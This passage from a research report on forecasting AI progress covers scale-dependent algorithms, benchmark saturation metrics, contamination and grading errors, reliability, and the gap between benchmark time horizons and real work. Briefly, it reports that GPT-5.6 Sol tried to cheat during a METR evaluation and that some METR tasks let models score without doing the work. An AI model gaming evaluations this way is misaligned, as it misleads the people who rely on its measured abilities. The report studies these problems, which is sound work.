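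The most important case was the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer, which dates from 2017 and underlies today's language models. In experiments with small models of up to 29 million parameters, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating these results gives the transformer an advantage of about 77-fold at 2017 compute budgets and 352-fold at 1.3 × 10²² operations, which Gundlach and colleagues take as the 2023 level.

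Correcting the balance between model size and text contributed another factor of 3.7 at the 2023 level, and the improvements that didn't depend on scale together contributed only 2.6. Multiplying all the contributions gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. With only 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain could be as small as 20-fold.

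The large figures are extrapolated a very long way from tiny models, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends heavily on how the LSTM scales. They also ran no experiments on training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* mentions scale-dependent methods as one possible source of much of the measured progress, but suggests that most of it might come from better data. Still, it would be unsafe to apply the chess result to language models, because a modern chess program plays very well on an old computer, whereas most of the transformer's advantage appears only with large amounts of compute.

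Scale-dependence matters to the new-method claim because a method whose advantage grows with compute has a larger effect if it is discovered later. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a method that would save a factor of 3 today but a factor of 100 after years of growth in compute. For the transformer, however, a six-year delay would have added only about one year of compute growth to the jump. With compute growing 4.1-fold a year, the transformer's 77-fold advantage in 2017 equalled about three years of growth. If nobody had found it until 2023, its advantage would have been 352-fold, or about four years of growth.

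Forethought thinks long delays are also unlikely, because a method's advantage becomes harder to miss as compute grows. Even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM on today's hardware. The exception would be a method that does worse than its rivals at small scale, a possibility Gundlach and colleagues raise. Researchers who tried it on small models would discard it, so its advantage could go unnoticed until somebody tested it in a very large run.

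The effect of a pause depends on what it restricts. One proposed international agreement would cap training runs at 10²⁴ operations. The proposal is based on the assumption that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, so after five years a run at the cap could do what now takes 243 times as much compute. If half of that progress, on a logarithmic scale, depended on ever larger training runs, the factor would be only about 16, and the cap would hold back AI for much longer. The reverse policy, which would slow research but let training runs grow to 10³² operations by 2035, looks much less promising to Forethought because larger runs would keep making new methods easier to find.

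OpenAI's proposal that developers agree not to pass certain levels of loss raises a related problem. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that developers could use the wait to look for better training methods. They could then apply those methods as soon as the limit rose, on top of any hardware they had accumulated. Scale-dependence reduces this risk somewhat, because it is hard to find out which methods work beyond the limit without training a model there.

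The claim about copies matters most if the copies do AI research. With fixed hardware, 100,000 artificial researchers could run many small experiments but few large ones, and might miss methods whose benefits appear only in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that this could make progress much slower, but counts it as evidence against such a slowdown that METR found no foreseeable bottleneck at Anthropic. Anthropic's experience is only a partial test, because the company did not have to hold its compute fixed while AI was speeding up its research.

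## How long does a benchmark last before models saturate it?

Most of the trends and jumps described so far come from benchmarks, which can compare models only while the models score in the middle range. Ho and colleagues point out that models now move through that range quickly. The rule of thumb about saturation is that a benchmark stops separating the best models within about five years, and that newer benchmarks saturate sooner than older ones did. Whether either claim is true depends partly on the meaning of "saturated", which people use in at least three ways.

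### Human level, ceiling or tie

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) treats a benchmark as saturated when models match human performance. Its chart rescales every benchmark so that the first model's score is −1 and the human score is 0. But the human score depends on who takes the test. When the MATH benchmark of competition problems appeared, a doctoral student in computer science scored about 40% on it, and a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%. Google's Minerva model passed the student in June 2022, but models caught up with the medallist only in 2024.

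Others use a fixed score near the ceiling. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, count a benchmark as saturated once any model reaches 80%. This rule is easy to apply, but the true ceiling may be below 100% if some answer keys are wrong. The saturation date can also depend on who runs the test. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, OpenAI reports 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra using its own setup. The organization that maintains the test measured 63%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

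Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, prefer to ask whether a benchmark can still distinguish the leading models, which it may well do after they pass human level. They call a benchmark saturated when the top scores are statistically tied and close to the highest score the test seems to allow. If the top scores are tied far below that, they call it stagnation, which a new kind of model can end. Akhtar and Reuel's (2026) slides for the paper give ARC-AGI-1, an older set of puzzles, as an example of stagnation that ended this way.

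To measure how close the tie is, Akhtar and colleagues use an index between 0 and 1:

S = exp(−(s₁ − s₅)² / SE²), where SE² = [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n

Here s₁ is the best score, s₅ is the fifth-best, and n is the number of questions. SE estimates how much two scores would differ by chance alone. When the gap between s₁ and s₅ is small compared with SE, the index is close to 1. An index of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation.

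Suppose the best model scores 0.95 and the fifth-best 0.93 on a test of 1,000 questions. Dividing by the square root of the number of questions, about 32, gives an SE of 0.06, three times the gap between the scores, and an index of about 0.89. Textbook statistics would divide by the number of questions itself. The SE would then be about 0.011, the gap would be almost twice the SE, and the index would be about 0.03. The choice of divisor therefore determines whether this leaderboard counts as highly saturated or hardly saturated.

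Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of each test's size because their tests range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise dominate the results. This is sensible for ranking benchmarks, but it treats a test of 1,000 questions as if it had 32. When they switched to the full test size, the ranking stayed much the same (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of benchmarks kept the same level of saturation. Their ranking is therefore more trustworthy than any count of saturated benchmarks.

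The label "low saturation" can also mislead. An index above about 0.02 means the gap is not statistically significant at the usual 95% level, so even the example's index of 0.03 indicates a statistical tie.

### Two benchmarks, several dates

GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and its hardest subset, Diamond, has 198 questions. Experts in the relevant fields averaged 65% on GPQA as a whole, and a group that OpenAI recruited scored about 70% on Diamond. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 73% on Diamond in September 2024, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 92% in November 2025.

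The top models had tied before that. On the leaderboard that Akhtar and colleagues used, the five best ranged from 82.9% to 87.7%, which gives an index of 0.88 for 198 questions but only 0.16 with the full test size. By September 2026, Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) listed its top three at 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%. The first and third are one and a half questions apart, and the index is 0.89 even with the full test size. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models.

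FrontierMath Tier 4 separated the leading models better after one of them neared the maximum score than when they all scored low. Epoch AI released this set of 50 research-level mathematics problems in July 2025. A few months later, GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 private problems (about 13%) and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved five, a difference that Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes as not statistically significant. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 97.6% for the new model and calls the tier saturated, but the other four models in its table range from 73% to 88%. The index for all five is 0.18 at the default setting and practically zero with the full test size.

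| Definition | GPQA Diamond | FrontierMath Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert human score passed | September 2024 | No standard human score |
| About 90% reached | November 2025 | September 2026 |
| Top models tied near the ceiling, default index | Late 2025 | Not yet in September 2026 |
| The same, with the full test size | Between late 2025 and September 2026 | Not yet in September 2026 |

### Seven lifetimes

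Most lists of beaten benchmarks use something like the ceiling definition, because its dates are the easiest to find. The next table does the same for seven well-known tests, in order of release. ARC-AGI-1, which is unrelated to the ARC Challenge science questions, tests whether the solver can infer a rule from a few coloured grids. Humanity's Last Exam contains 2,500 questions written by specialists in many subjects.

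| Benchmark | Released | First best score | About 90% reached | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 21% (2020) | December 2025 | 73 months |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 49% | December 2023 | 39 months |
| MATH | March 2021 | 7% | September 2024 | 42 months |
| GSM8K | October 2021 | 55% | March 2023 | 17 months |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 39% | November 2025 | 24 months |
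| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 8% | Not yet (74% in November 2026) | Over 22 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | 6% | September 2026 | 14 months |

Several of these dates could change depending on which results count. Google's Gemini Ultra reached 90% on MMLU by combining 32 sampled answers to each question, but it scored 84% with the standard prompt. Models didn't reach 90% under more ordinary conditions until 2024. On ARC-AGI-1, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% in December 2024 at a very high cost per puzzle. Counting that score as "about 90%" would shorten the benchmark's lifetime by a year. The 90% score on MATH comes from a sample of 500 of its problems. The 74% on Humanity's Last Exam is Anthropic's figure for Claude Fable 5.2 using tools such as web search, which the first models tested did not have.

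Epoch AI revised FrontierMath Tier 4 while models' scores on it were still rising. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reports the first top score, 6.3% by OpenAI's o4-mini. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists a later score of 19% for Gemini 3 Pro, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the problems and removed seven (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*), so the early and late scores are not strictly comparable. Removing seven of 50 problems can't account for a rise from 38% to 98%, although the corrections may have contributed to it.

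### Are lifetimes getting shorter?

The table seems to support the claim that benchmarks saturate ever faster. The oldest test lasted six years and the newest lasted 14 months.

Kiela and colleagues wrote in 2021 that models used to need decades to pass human performance and now needed only a few years. Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone calls for testing speech recognition, dates from 1992, and Microsoft announced human parity on it in 2016. GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, lasted about a year, although its designers had described it as beyond the methods of the time. *Dynatask* (2022) makes a similar comparison but says the older tests took only "several years", which is hard to reconcile with Switchboard's 24 years.

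After GLUE the trend reversed for a time. Models had quickly saturated GLUE and its successor SuperGLUE, so researchers built much harder tests and began to test models with few or no worked examples. *Plotting Progress in AI*, Contextual AI's 2023 update of the Dynabench chart, shows slightly less steep curves for these newer tests. MMLU and MATH, which belong to this generation, both lasted more than three years. A forecaster who concluded from GLUE in 2019 that future benchmarks would last less than a year would have been badly wrong about both.

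New benchmarks have therefore not always saturated faster than the ones before them. Benchmark lifetimes could still have shrunk over the long run, or since 2020, but the usual evidence has a flaw that makes them seem to shrink even when they don't.

### The benchmarks that are not on the list

A list of beaten benchmarks compiled in 2026 can include a test released in 2024 only if that test lasted two years or less. A 2024 test that lasts five years won't appear on the list until 2029. Older benchmarks have had more time to be beaten, so the list includes both those that were beaten quickly and those that lasted longer.

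Suppose that lifetimes have not changed at all, and that every benchmark, whenever it appeared, was equally likely to last one, two, three, four, five or six years. The true average is always 3.5 years. Someone who compiles a list of beaten benchmarks at the end of 2026 would nevertheless find this:

| Released at the end of | Share already beaten | Average lifetime of those on the list |
|---|---|---|
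| 2020 | 100% | 3.5 years |
| 2022 | 67% | 2.5 years |
| 2024 | 33% | 1.5 years |
| 2025 | 17% | 1 year |

The apparent lifetime falls by more than two thirds, purely because the survivors are missing.

The website Live in the Future lists how long six benchmarks lasted, from about eight years for ImageNet to about a year and a half for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. It concludes that a test launched after 2020 typically lasts about two years. The list includes only benchmarks with a documented saturation date, so it leaves out any that models have not yet saturated.

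Deveci and Ataman collected the 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used to present their models. At least one of these companies had reported a score above 80% on 27 of them, but none had on the other 25. Of those 25, fifteen dated from 2025, eight from 2024 and two from earlier. At most 37 of the 52 benchmarks came out before 2025, so at least 27% of the older ones (10 of 37) had not passed 80%. Deveci and Ataman's conclusion that benchmarks saturate rapidly, with nearly all those from before 2025 already above 80%, is therefore too strong.

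Including the unbeaten benchmarks can also change the typical lifetime a great deal. The median lifetime of the 27 beaten benchmarks is the fourteenth shortest. If all 25 unbeaten benchmarks outlast them, the median of the whole collection lies between the two longest lifetimes among the beaten ones. Many of the unbeaten benchmarks were only a few months old, so some will turn out to be short-lived, and the true median lies somewhere between these two values.

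One fair comparison is whether each benchmark reached 90% within two years. Of the four tests in the table from before 2022, only GSM8K did. Of the three later ones, GPQA Diamond did so narrowly and Tier 4 easily, while Humanity's Last Exam is still 16 points short, and its two years end in late January 2027. One in four against two in three so far suggests a speed-up, but seven benchmarks is a very small sample.

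Another approach is to measure how fast scores rise, which also works for benchmarks that models haven't saturated. Odds of success are a convenient scale because a few points are harder to gain near the ceiling than in the middle. For each benchmark, we can calculate the average yearly growth in the odds from the earliest best score to 90%, or to the current 74% for Humanity's Last Exam. MMLU and GPQA questions have four options, so it makes sense to first subtract the score expected from guessing.

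The odds grew 1.9-fold a year on ARC-AGI-1, 2.2-fold on MMLU, about fourfold on MATH and GSM8K, fivefold on GPQA Diamond, almost sevenfold on Humanity's Last Exam and 67-fold on Tier 4. The benchmarks are listed in order of release, and the rate rises throughout. So, at least among these seven, the omission of surviving benchmarks does not fully explain the speed-up.

How long a benchmark lasts may depend little on when it was released. MMLU's scores rose mostly between 2020 and 2023, while Tier 4's rose entirely in 2025 and 2026, when AI in general was improving faster. So scores on older benchmarks that are still unbeaten should also be rising faster now. A benchmark's subject matters at least as much as the period. Models worked on Humanity's Last Exam and Tier 4 during almost the same months, yet the odds of a correct answer grew about ten times as fast on Tier 4, which is all mathematics,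 a subject in which models have made exceptional progress.

A benchmark with faster growth can still last longer. At their average pace so far, scores on Humanity's Last Exam would reach 90% around the middle of 2027. The exam would have lasted about 29 months, longer than GPQA Diamond, because models started with much lower odds of answering correctly.

### What happened to ordinary benchmarks before 2022

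These seven tests are all famous, unlike most benchmarks. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) used data on 3,765 benchmarks in language and computer vision from Papers With Code, a public website that collected results. Many of these benchmarks never caught on; only about half had results from three or more dates.

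The analysis of how records develop covers only series with at least five record scores over at least a year. A clustering program sorted the 1,079 series that qualified, from 654 benchmarks, by shape. In 460 of them (43%), the record rose more or less continuously. In 378 (35%), it rose early and then levelled off. The remaining 241 (22%) stayed nearly flat for a long time and then shot up.

The record is much more varied than the rule of thumb suggests. On some benchmarks, scores stay flat and then rise quickly, so a flat record doesn't mean models have reached a ceiling. ARC-AGI-1 would be one of these. Its best score rose only from 21% in 2020 to about a third in early 2024, before o3 reached 87.5% at the end of that year.

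However, the 35% is not a saturation rate, because Ott and colleagues rescaled each curve to its own lowest and highest values, so a record that stops at 60% has the same shape as one that stops at 99%. A record can also level off because researchers lose interest. The website covered only about a third of the record-setting results in a sample they checked, and a missing late result would make a rising curve look flat. The 35% also leaves out some curves that were still rising in 2022 and have since reached their ceilings.

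They concluded that many benchmarks quickly approach saturation or stagnation, and that this was most marked in recent years. Their data support the first claim, provided that stagnation is counted along with saturation. The second claim again has the problem that recent benchmarks had less time to level off slowly, so those that leveled off at all were more likely to have done so quickly.

### Sixty benchmarks, saturated or not

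Akhtar and colleagues avoid several of these problems because they chose their benchmarks without requiring that models had beaten them. They went through 61 reports by major AI developers from January 2022 to November 2025, looked for text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five of them, and added others to cover more languages and formats. The final 60 benchmarks were between one month and nine and a half years old. Of these, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, including 14 with at least 0.9.

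When benchmarks that models have not yet saturated are included, age makes little difference. Of the benchmarks up to two years old, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This rise is not statistically significant on its own. If each age group held about 20 benchmarks, the 12-point difference would be smaller than its standard error.

Of the benchmarks older than five years, 45% could still separate the leading models to some extent, which at face value contradicts the first half of the rule. That figure is probably too high, partly because many public leaderboards omit the newest models, which makes the top scores on old tests look less tightly clustered. Deveci and Ataman also observed that developers tend to stop reporting a benchmark once they do well on it, so tests that models beat before 2022 were less likely to get into the collection.

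If 43% of benchmarks saturated within two years and the rest continued at that pace, about 75% would be saturated after five years, well above the 54.5% that Akhtar and colleagues found. Perhaps new benchmarks saturate faster than the old ones did at the same age. Or perhaps benchmarks differ a lot, so that the easy ones saturate quickly and the others last. Some young benchmarks may also be stagnating. LiveBench, which its makers update regularly, has an index of 0.99 although its best models score only about 79%. To distinguish between these explanations, someone would have to calculate the index for the same benchmarks year after year.

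When Akhtar and colleagues put all the properties of the benchmarks into one statistical model, age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Older tests were more saturated, and larger tests were less saturated. But the effect of size is partly built into the formula. With scores of 0.95 and 0.93, the same models produce an index of 0.97 on a test of 100 questions and 0.70 on a test of 10,000. The formula is right to account for size, because larger tests measure more finely, but this built-in effect is not evidence that larger tests take longer to reach their ceiling.

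A study of 60 benchmarks found no sign that keeping the test questions private delays saturation, but only four of the benchmarks were private, so it had little chance of detecting a delay. Even if none of the four had been highly saturated, there would be about a 7% chance of that happening if privacy made no difference. Forecasters should therefore treat the effect of privacy as unknown.

Comparisons between larger groups of tests are more informative. Tests that require a written answer were about as saturated as multiple-choice tests of similar age. English-only tests were more saturated than multilingual ones, but they were also 16 months older on average, which could explain the difference. Expert-written tests were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age, and Akhtar and colleagues mention ARC-AGI as one that had stayed unsaturated. On ARC-AGI-1, however, all five models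 with a score in OpenAI's table now get between 97.5% and 98.5%.

### How much time a harder test buys

Designers have some control over how long a benchmark lasts, because they decide how hard it is at the start. In the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, on a benchmark with a slope of 0.2, a model needs to gain 22 points to go from 10% to 90%, and 34 points to go from 1% to 90%. If the best models gain 15 points a year, the benchmark lasts about 18 months if they start at 10% and about 27 months if they start at 1%. If progress doubles in speed, both lifetimes halve, and so does the gap between them.

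Models can still score far below the maximum on new tests. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra lists roughly thirty tests of ability, and the best score by any model was below 90% on about two thirds of them. On AutomationBench, for example, the best score was 41%. This sample is biased too, since companies have little reason to keep reporting tests that every model passes.

Epoch AI went further with a benchmark of unsolved problems, which *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced on September 1, 2026. It consists of 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026, and a model must prove or disprove each one in a form that a computer can check. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models a budget of $300 per problem, and GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or two problems. If the odds grow as fast as they did on Tier 4, models will reach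 90% in early 2028. If they grow only as fast as on Humanity's Last Exam, models will get there in about autumn 2029, though some of the conjectures may stay unsolved for much longer.

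## Does a saturated benchmark mean that the ability has arrived?

GPT-6 Astra got a near-perfect score on FrontierMath Tier 4 but only about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects. According to Akhtar and colleagues, a saturated task counts as solved only if the benchmark was a valid test of it. Forecasters often overlook this condition and treat a saturated benchmark as proof that the ability it is named after is now available for use.

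### Leaked questions and faulty marking

A model may have seen the test questions during training. If it has memorized a share m of the answers and gets a share p of the others right, its score is m + (1 − m)p. A model with a true ability of 50% can reach 58% by memorizing 16% of the answers, while a model with a true ability of 80% would have to memorize 40% to reach 88%.

Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI tested whether models had memorized GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They had people write 1,205 new school math problems without help from AI, and matched them to the originals in difficulty. Accuracy dropped by up to 8% on the new problems. Models that gave the original questions a high probability, a sign of having seen them, tended to drop more. But the leading models of the time did about equally well on both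 sets, so memorization can't explain why they saturated GSM8K.

Faulty marking can distort scores even more. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix a real bug in an open-source program, and hidden tests determine whether the fix works. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reviewed 138 tasks, out of 500, that its model o3 had not solved consistently. At least 59.4% of those 138, or 82 tasks, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Some tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned. A model that fixed every bug correctly might therefore score only about 84%. The best score at the time was about 81%.

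OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce the original fix, or details of the task description, for some problems. A model that reproduces the fix also reproduces the function name, so it can pass a test that a correct but independent solution would fail. Near the top of this benchmark, a higher score could therefore reflect more memorization instead of better programming.

Errors in the answer key also limit scores on MMLU. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating. METR found similar faults in its own tasks. In January 2026 it removed 15 of the original 170 and redefined another 40, mostly because the descriptions were confusing, the scoring was wrong, or a model could easily earn the points without doing the work. When METR (2026) evaluated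 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model tried to cheat, and its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted those attempts.

Scores can also understate what people can do with a model. The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticizes METR for not testing Claude Code or Codex, the programs through which many engineers use these models. It attributes much of the practical progress between April and December 2025 to such programs. If so, that progress would have been missing from METR's chart.

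### Right once and right every time

Even a valid, correctly marked score usually measures the share of questions a model answers correctly on one attempt, but someone who relies on a model for routine work needs it to be right every time.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, built from questions that some model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but they averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of the same question.

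The drop from 97% to 86% means that the errors are spread over many questions that the model usually gets right. If it always failed the same 3% of questions, it would still score 97% when asked again. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would succeed five times in a row about 86% of the time. It would finish a job with twenty such steps without an error only 54% of the time.

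The errors were also concentrated in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers and where extra reasoning helped far less than it did on text. The exam makes models look somewhat less reliable than they are in general, because its designers started from known failures. But it is good evidence that a model can score 97% and still get questions wrong that most people would find trivial.

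### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) comes closer to paid work by testing AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, game development, video animation and data analysis. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours. An AI agent receives the same brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

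The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

The low score in 2025 was therefore a poor predictor of the 2026 score. The odds of success grew about 27-fold in 13 months, or 21-fold a year, which is three times as fast as on Humanity's Last Exam and about a third as fast as on FrontierMath Tier 4. A forecaster who expected the messiness of freelance work to protect it would have underestimated the speed of progress, but would have been right that strong exam results didn't yet imply success at such work.

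The index is still a benchmark, and a success rate of 41% doesn't mean that AI could take over 41% of such jobs. The index leaves out work that requires talking to the client. Someone also has to find out which four projects in ten are good enough, and checking an architectural drawing can take a professional a good part of the time needed to make one.

### Work that needs judgment

Many tasks have no answer key, and their results may become clear only months later. Kinniment and colleagues at METR tested models on tasks like these and on programming. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at one of the tasks, grading philosophical arguments.

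The published accounts of another task, designing new AI evaluations, are hard to reconcile. METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, but METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Perhaps a design can pass the bar without being good enough for METR to use. Either way, the models improved over the year. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, which is understandable when the scale consists of a few verbal grades.

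*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests judgment more precisely. A model reads two proposals for AI safety research and picks the better one, and its score is how often it agrees with experienced researchers. The benchmark includes only the 92 pairs about which the researchers felt strongly. Human researchers agree with its labels an estimated 77% of the time, and Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the model's margin over chance was little more than a third of the human margin. With so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing.

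METR found the same contrast within a single model. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Five months later, METR (2026) called Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1, but specifically on verifiable tasks.

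These tests are small, and agreement with human experts is an imperfect standard when the experts often disagree with each other. But the tests support the same conclusion, and they concern the skill a researcher needs before there is any task to put in a benchmark.

### Time horizons inside and outside the companies

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the best-known charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR-style time horizons and compares them with horizons for actual work inside OpenAI and Google, all at 80% success. When he matches the models, the converted horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. On September 1, 2026, the converted horizon for the frontier was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies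 internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

OpenAI published its data in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The table's first two rows show OpenAI's estimates of how often agents completed research tasks without human help, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The other two rows come from fitting the type of curve METR uses to those rates, treating the bands as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

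| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | – |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | – |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The implied 80% horizon of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12 minutes, so Naam's number for OpenAI looks about right. But the 16 minutes is an extrapolation, far below the shortest tasks in the data used here, which take two hours.

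The choice of 80% matters a great deal. At 50%, OpenAI's internal horizon doubled in about five months, not much slower than the 3.6 months on METR's chart. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the gap at 50% is about 18-fold. The gap is widening at both levels, as Naam claims, but only slowly at 50%.

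The 80% horizon may move so little because success depends heavily on the kind of task. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI estimates success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models. If agents usually fail at some kinds of work, even on short tasks, the overall success rate can't reach 80% until they improve at those kinds.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, and says that humans remain involved in the parts that AI is automating. This is consistent with Naam's general picture, but it is a judgment about research as a whole, so it neither confirms nor contradicts a horizon of 9 minutes.

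### Replies to Naam

The main reply is that the two horizons measure different tasks. METR's tasks mostly come with complete instructions and a program that scores the result. Lee points out that workplace tasks depend on other tasks and other people, that the goal can change along the way, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the work is good. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI says its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original tasks.

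The human times differ too. When Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the time horizon in 2025, they also found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on real programming tasks from METR's own software. METR's times come mostly from people who are new to the task. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the company's code, familiarity alone could explain most of the 18-fold gap at 50%. This reply makes the two sets of figures compatible, but it supports Naam on the practical question, because an employer who wants to know what AI can take over from experienced staff needs the shorter horizon.

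Transformer's *Against the METR graph* makes the related criticism that no model at the time succeeded on more than 30% of the messiest half of the original tasks. However, Kwa and colleagues had found that models were improving at similar rates on the messier and tidier tasks. If this is still true, performance on the messy tasks is lower but following the same trend.

Another objection, which Naam lists, is that some tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask for something that can't work, or the agent may lack access to the necessary files, and METR's selected tasks exclude most such cases. If a fifth of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, refitting the curve to the rest would give an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes instead of 16. Naam's 26.7 hours would still be 36 times as long, so impossible tasks would explain only a small part of the gap.

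Naam also discusses whether the ECI is the right starting point. A 50% horizon of 40 hours would normally go with an 80% horizon of around 10 hours, much less than the 26.7 hours that Naam gets by converting ECI scores. Part of the 133-fold ratio therefore probably comes from the conversion. Dividing 10 hours by 16 minutes gives a ratio of about 37, close to the 33 that Naam finds when matching the models.

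The remaining objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. Fable 5.2's score on the Remote Labor Index, about twice GPT-6 Astra's, gives this some support. But Naam complains that Anthropic has not released comparable data, and outsiders can't check the objection until Anthropic publishes success rates like OpenAI's.

How capable OpenAI's agents appear depends heavily on which tasks are counted. In September 2026, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, OpenAI's agents were completing only 35% of tasks of four to eight hours without help. Both statements can be true, because the goal concerns well-defined tasks, while the 35% figure covers whatever tasks researchers give the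 agents. OpenAI also notes that agents are handling increasingly complex tasks, so the success rates may understate how much they have improved.

An experiment avoids this problem by giving everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours to make a training script run faster, with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. So the better model saved people time, at least on one task with a clear number to improve.

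### How long the lag has been

We can estimate the lag from benchmark to use by finding when the best model on METR's chart first reached the horizon that a given result at work implies. The table above gives the horizons for OpenAI's tasks. For the Remote Labor Index, the calculation treats every project as an 11.5-hour task and assumes that each doubling of length lowers success as it did in the earlier example of METR's curve (β = 0.7).

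| Result nearer to real work | Implied 50% horizon | When the best models reached it on METR's tasks | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal tasks, March 2026 | 51 minutes | December 2024 to February 2025 | 13–15 months |
| OpenAI's internal tasks, October 2026 | 2.2 hours | April to August 2025 | 14–18 months |
| Remote Labor Index, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 3.1 hours | April to August 2025 | 13–17 months |
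| Remote Labor Index, Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 8.1 hours | December 2025 to February 2026 | 9–11 months |

The lag has therefore been roughly 9 to 18 months where it can be estimated. OpenAI's internal tasks and GPT-6 Astra's freelance score involve quite different work, so their agreement is encouraging, but they are only two sources, and METR's horizons are uncertain by a factor of two. The lag is longer for people who need reliability. At 80% success, OpenAI's October figure corresponds to the models of early 2025, about 20 months earlier.

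In March 2025, when the best model's time horizon was about an hour, METR wrote that models could not reliably handle even fairly low-skilled computer work such as remote executive assistance. A forecaster who took that horizon to mean that models could do hour-long office tasks would have been at least a year too early.

In mathematics there has been almost no lag between benchmark results and real work, because a computer-checked proof is already a finished product. GPT-6 Astra's results on Tier 4 and on the open Erdős conjectures came in the same month. For judgment the lag can't be measured yet, since models still do worse than people on the few tests of it that exist.

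## How well did forecasters do, and which rules would have served them better?

A rule of thumb is useful only if it produces better forecasts than people make without it. Since 2021, several groups have collected numerical predictions about AI for specific dates, and enough of those dates have passed to compare the forecasters' accuracy with that of the rules.

### One announcement on MATH

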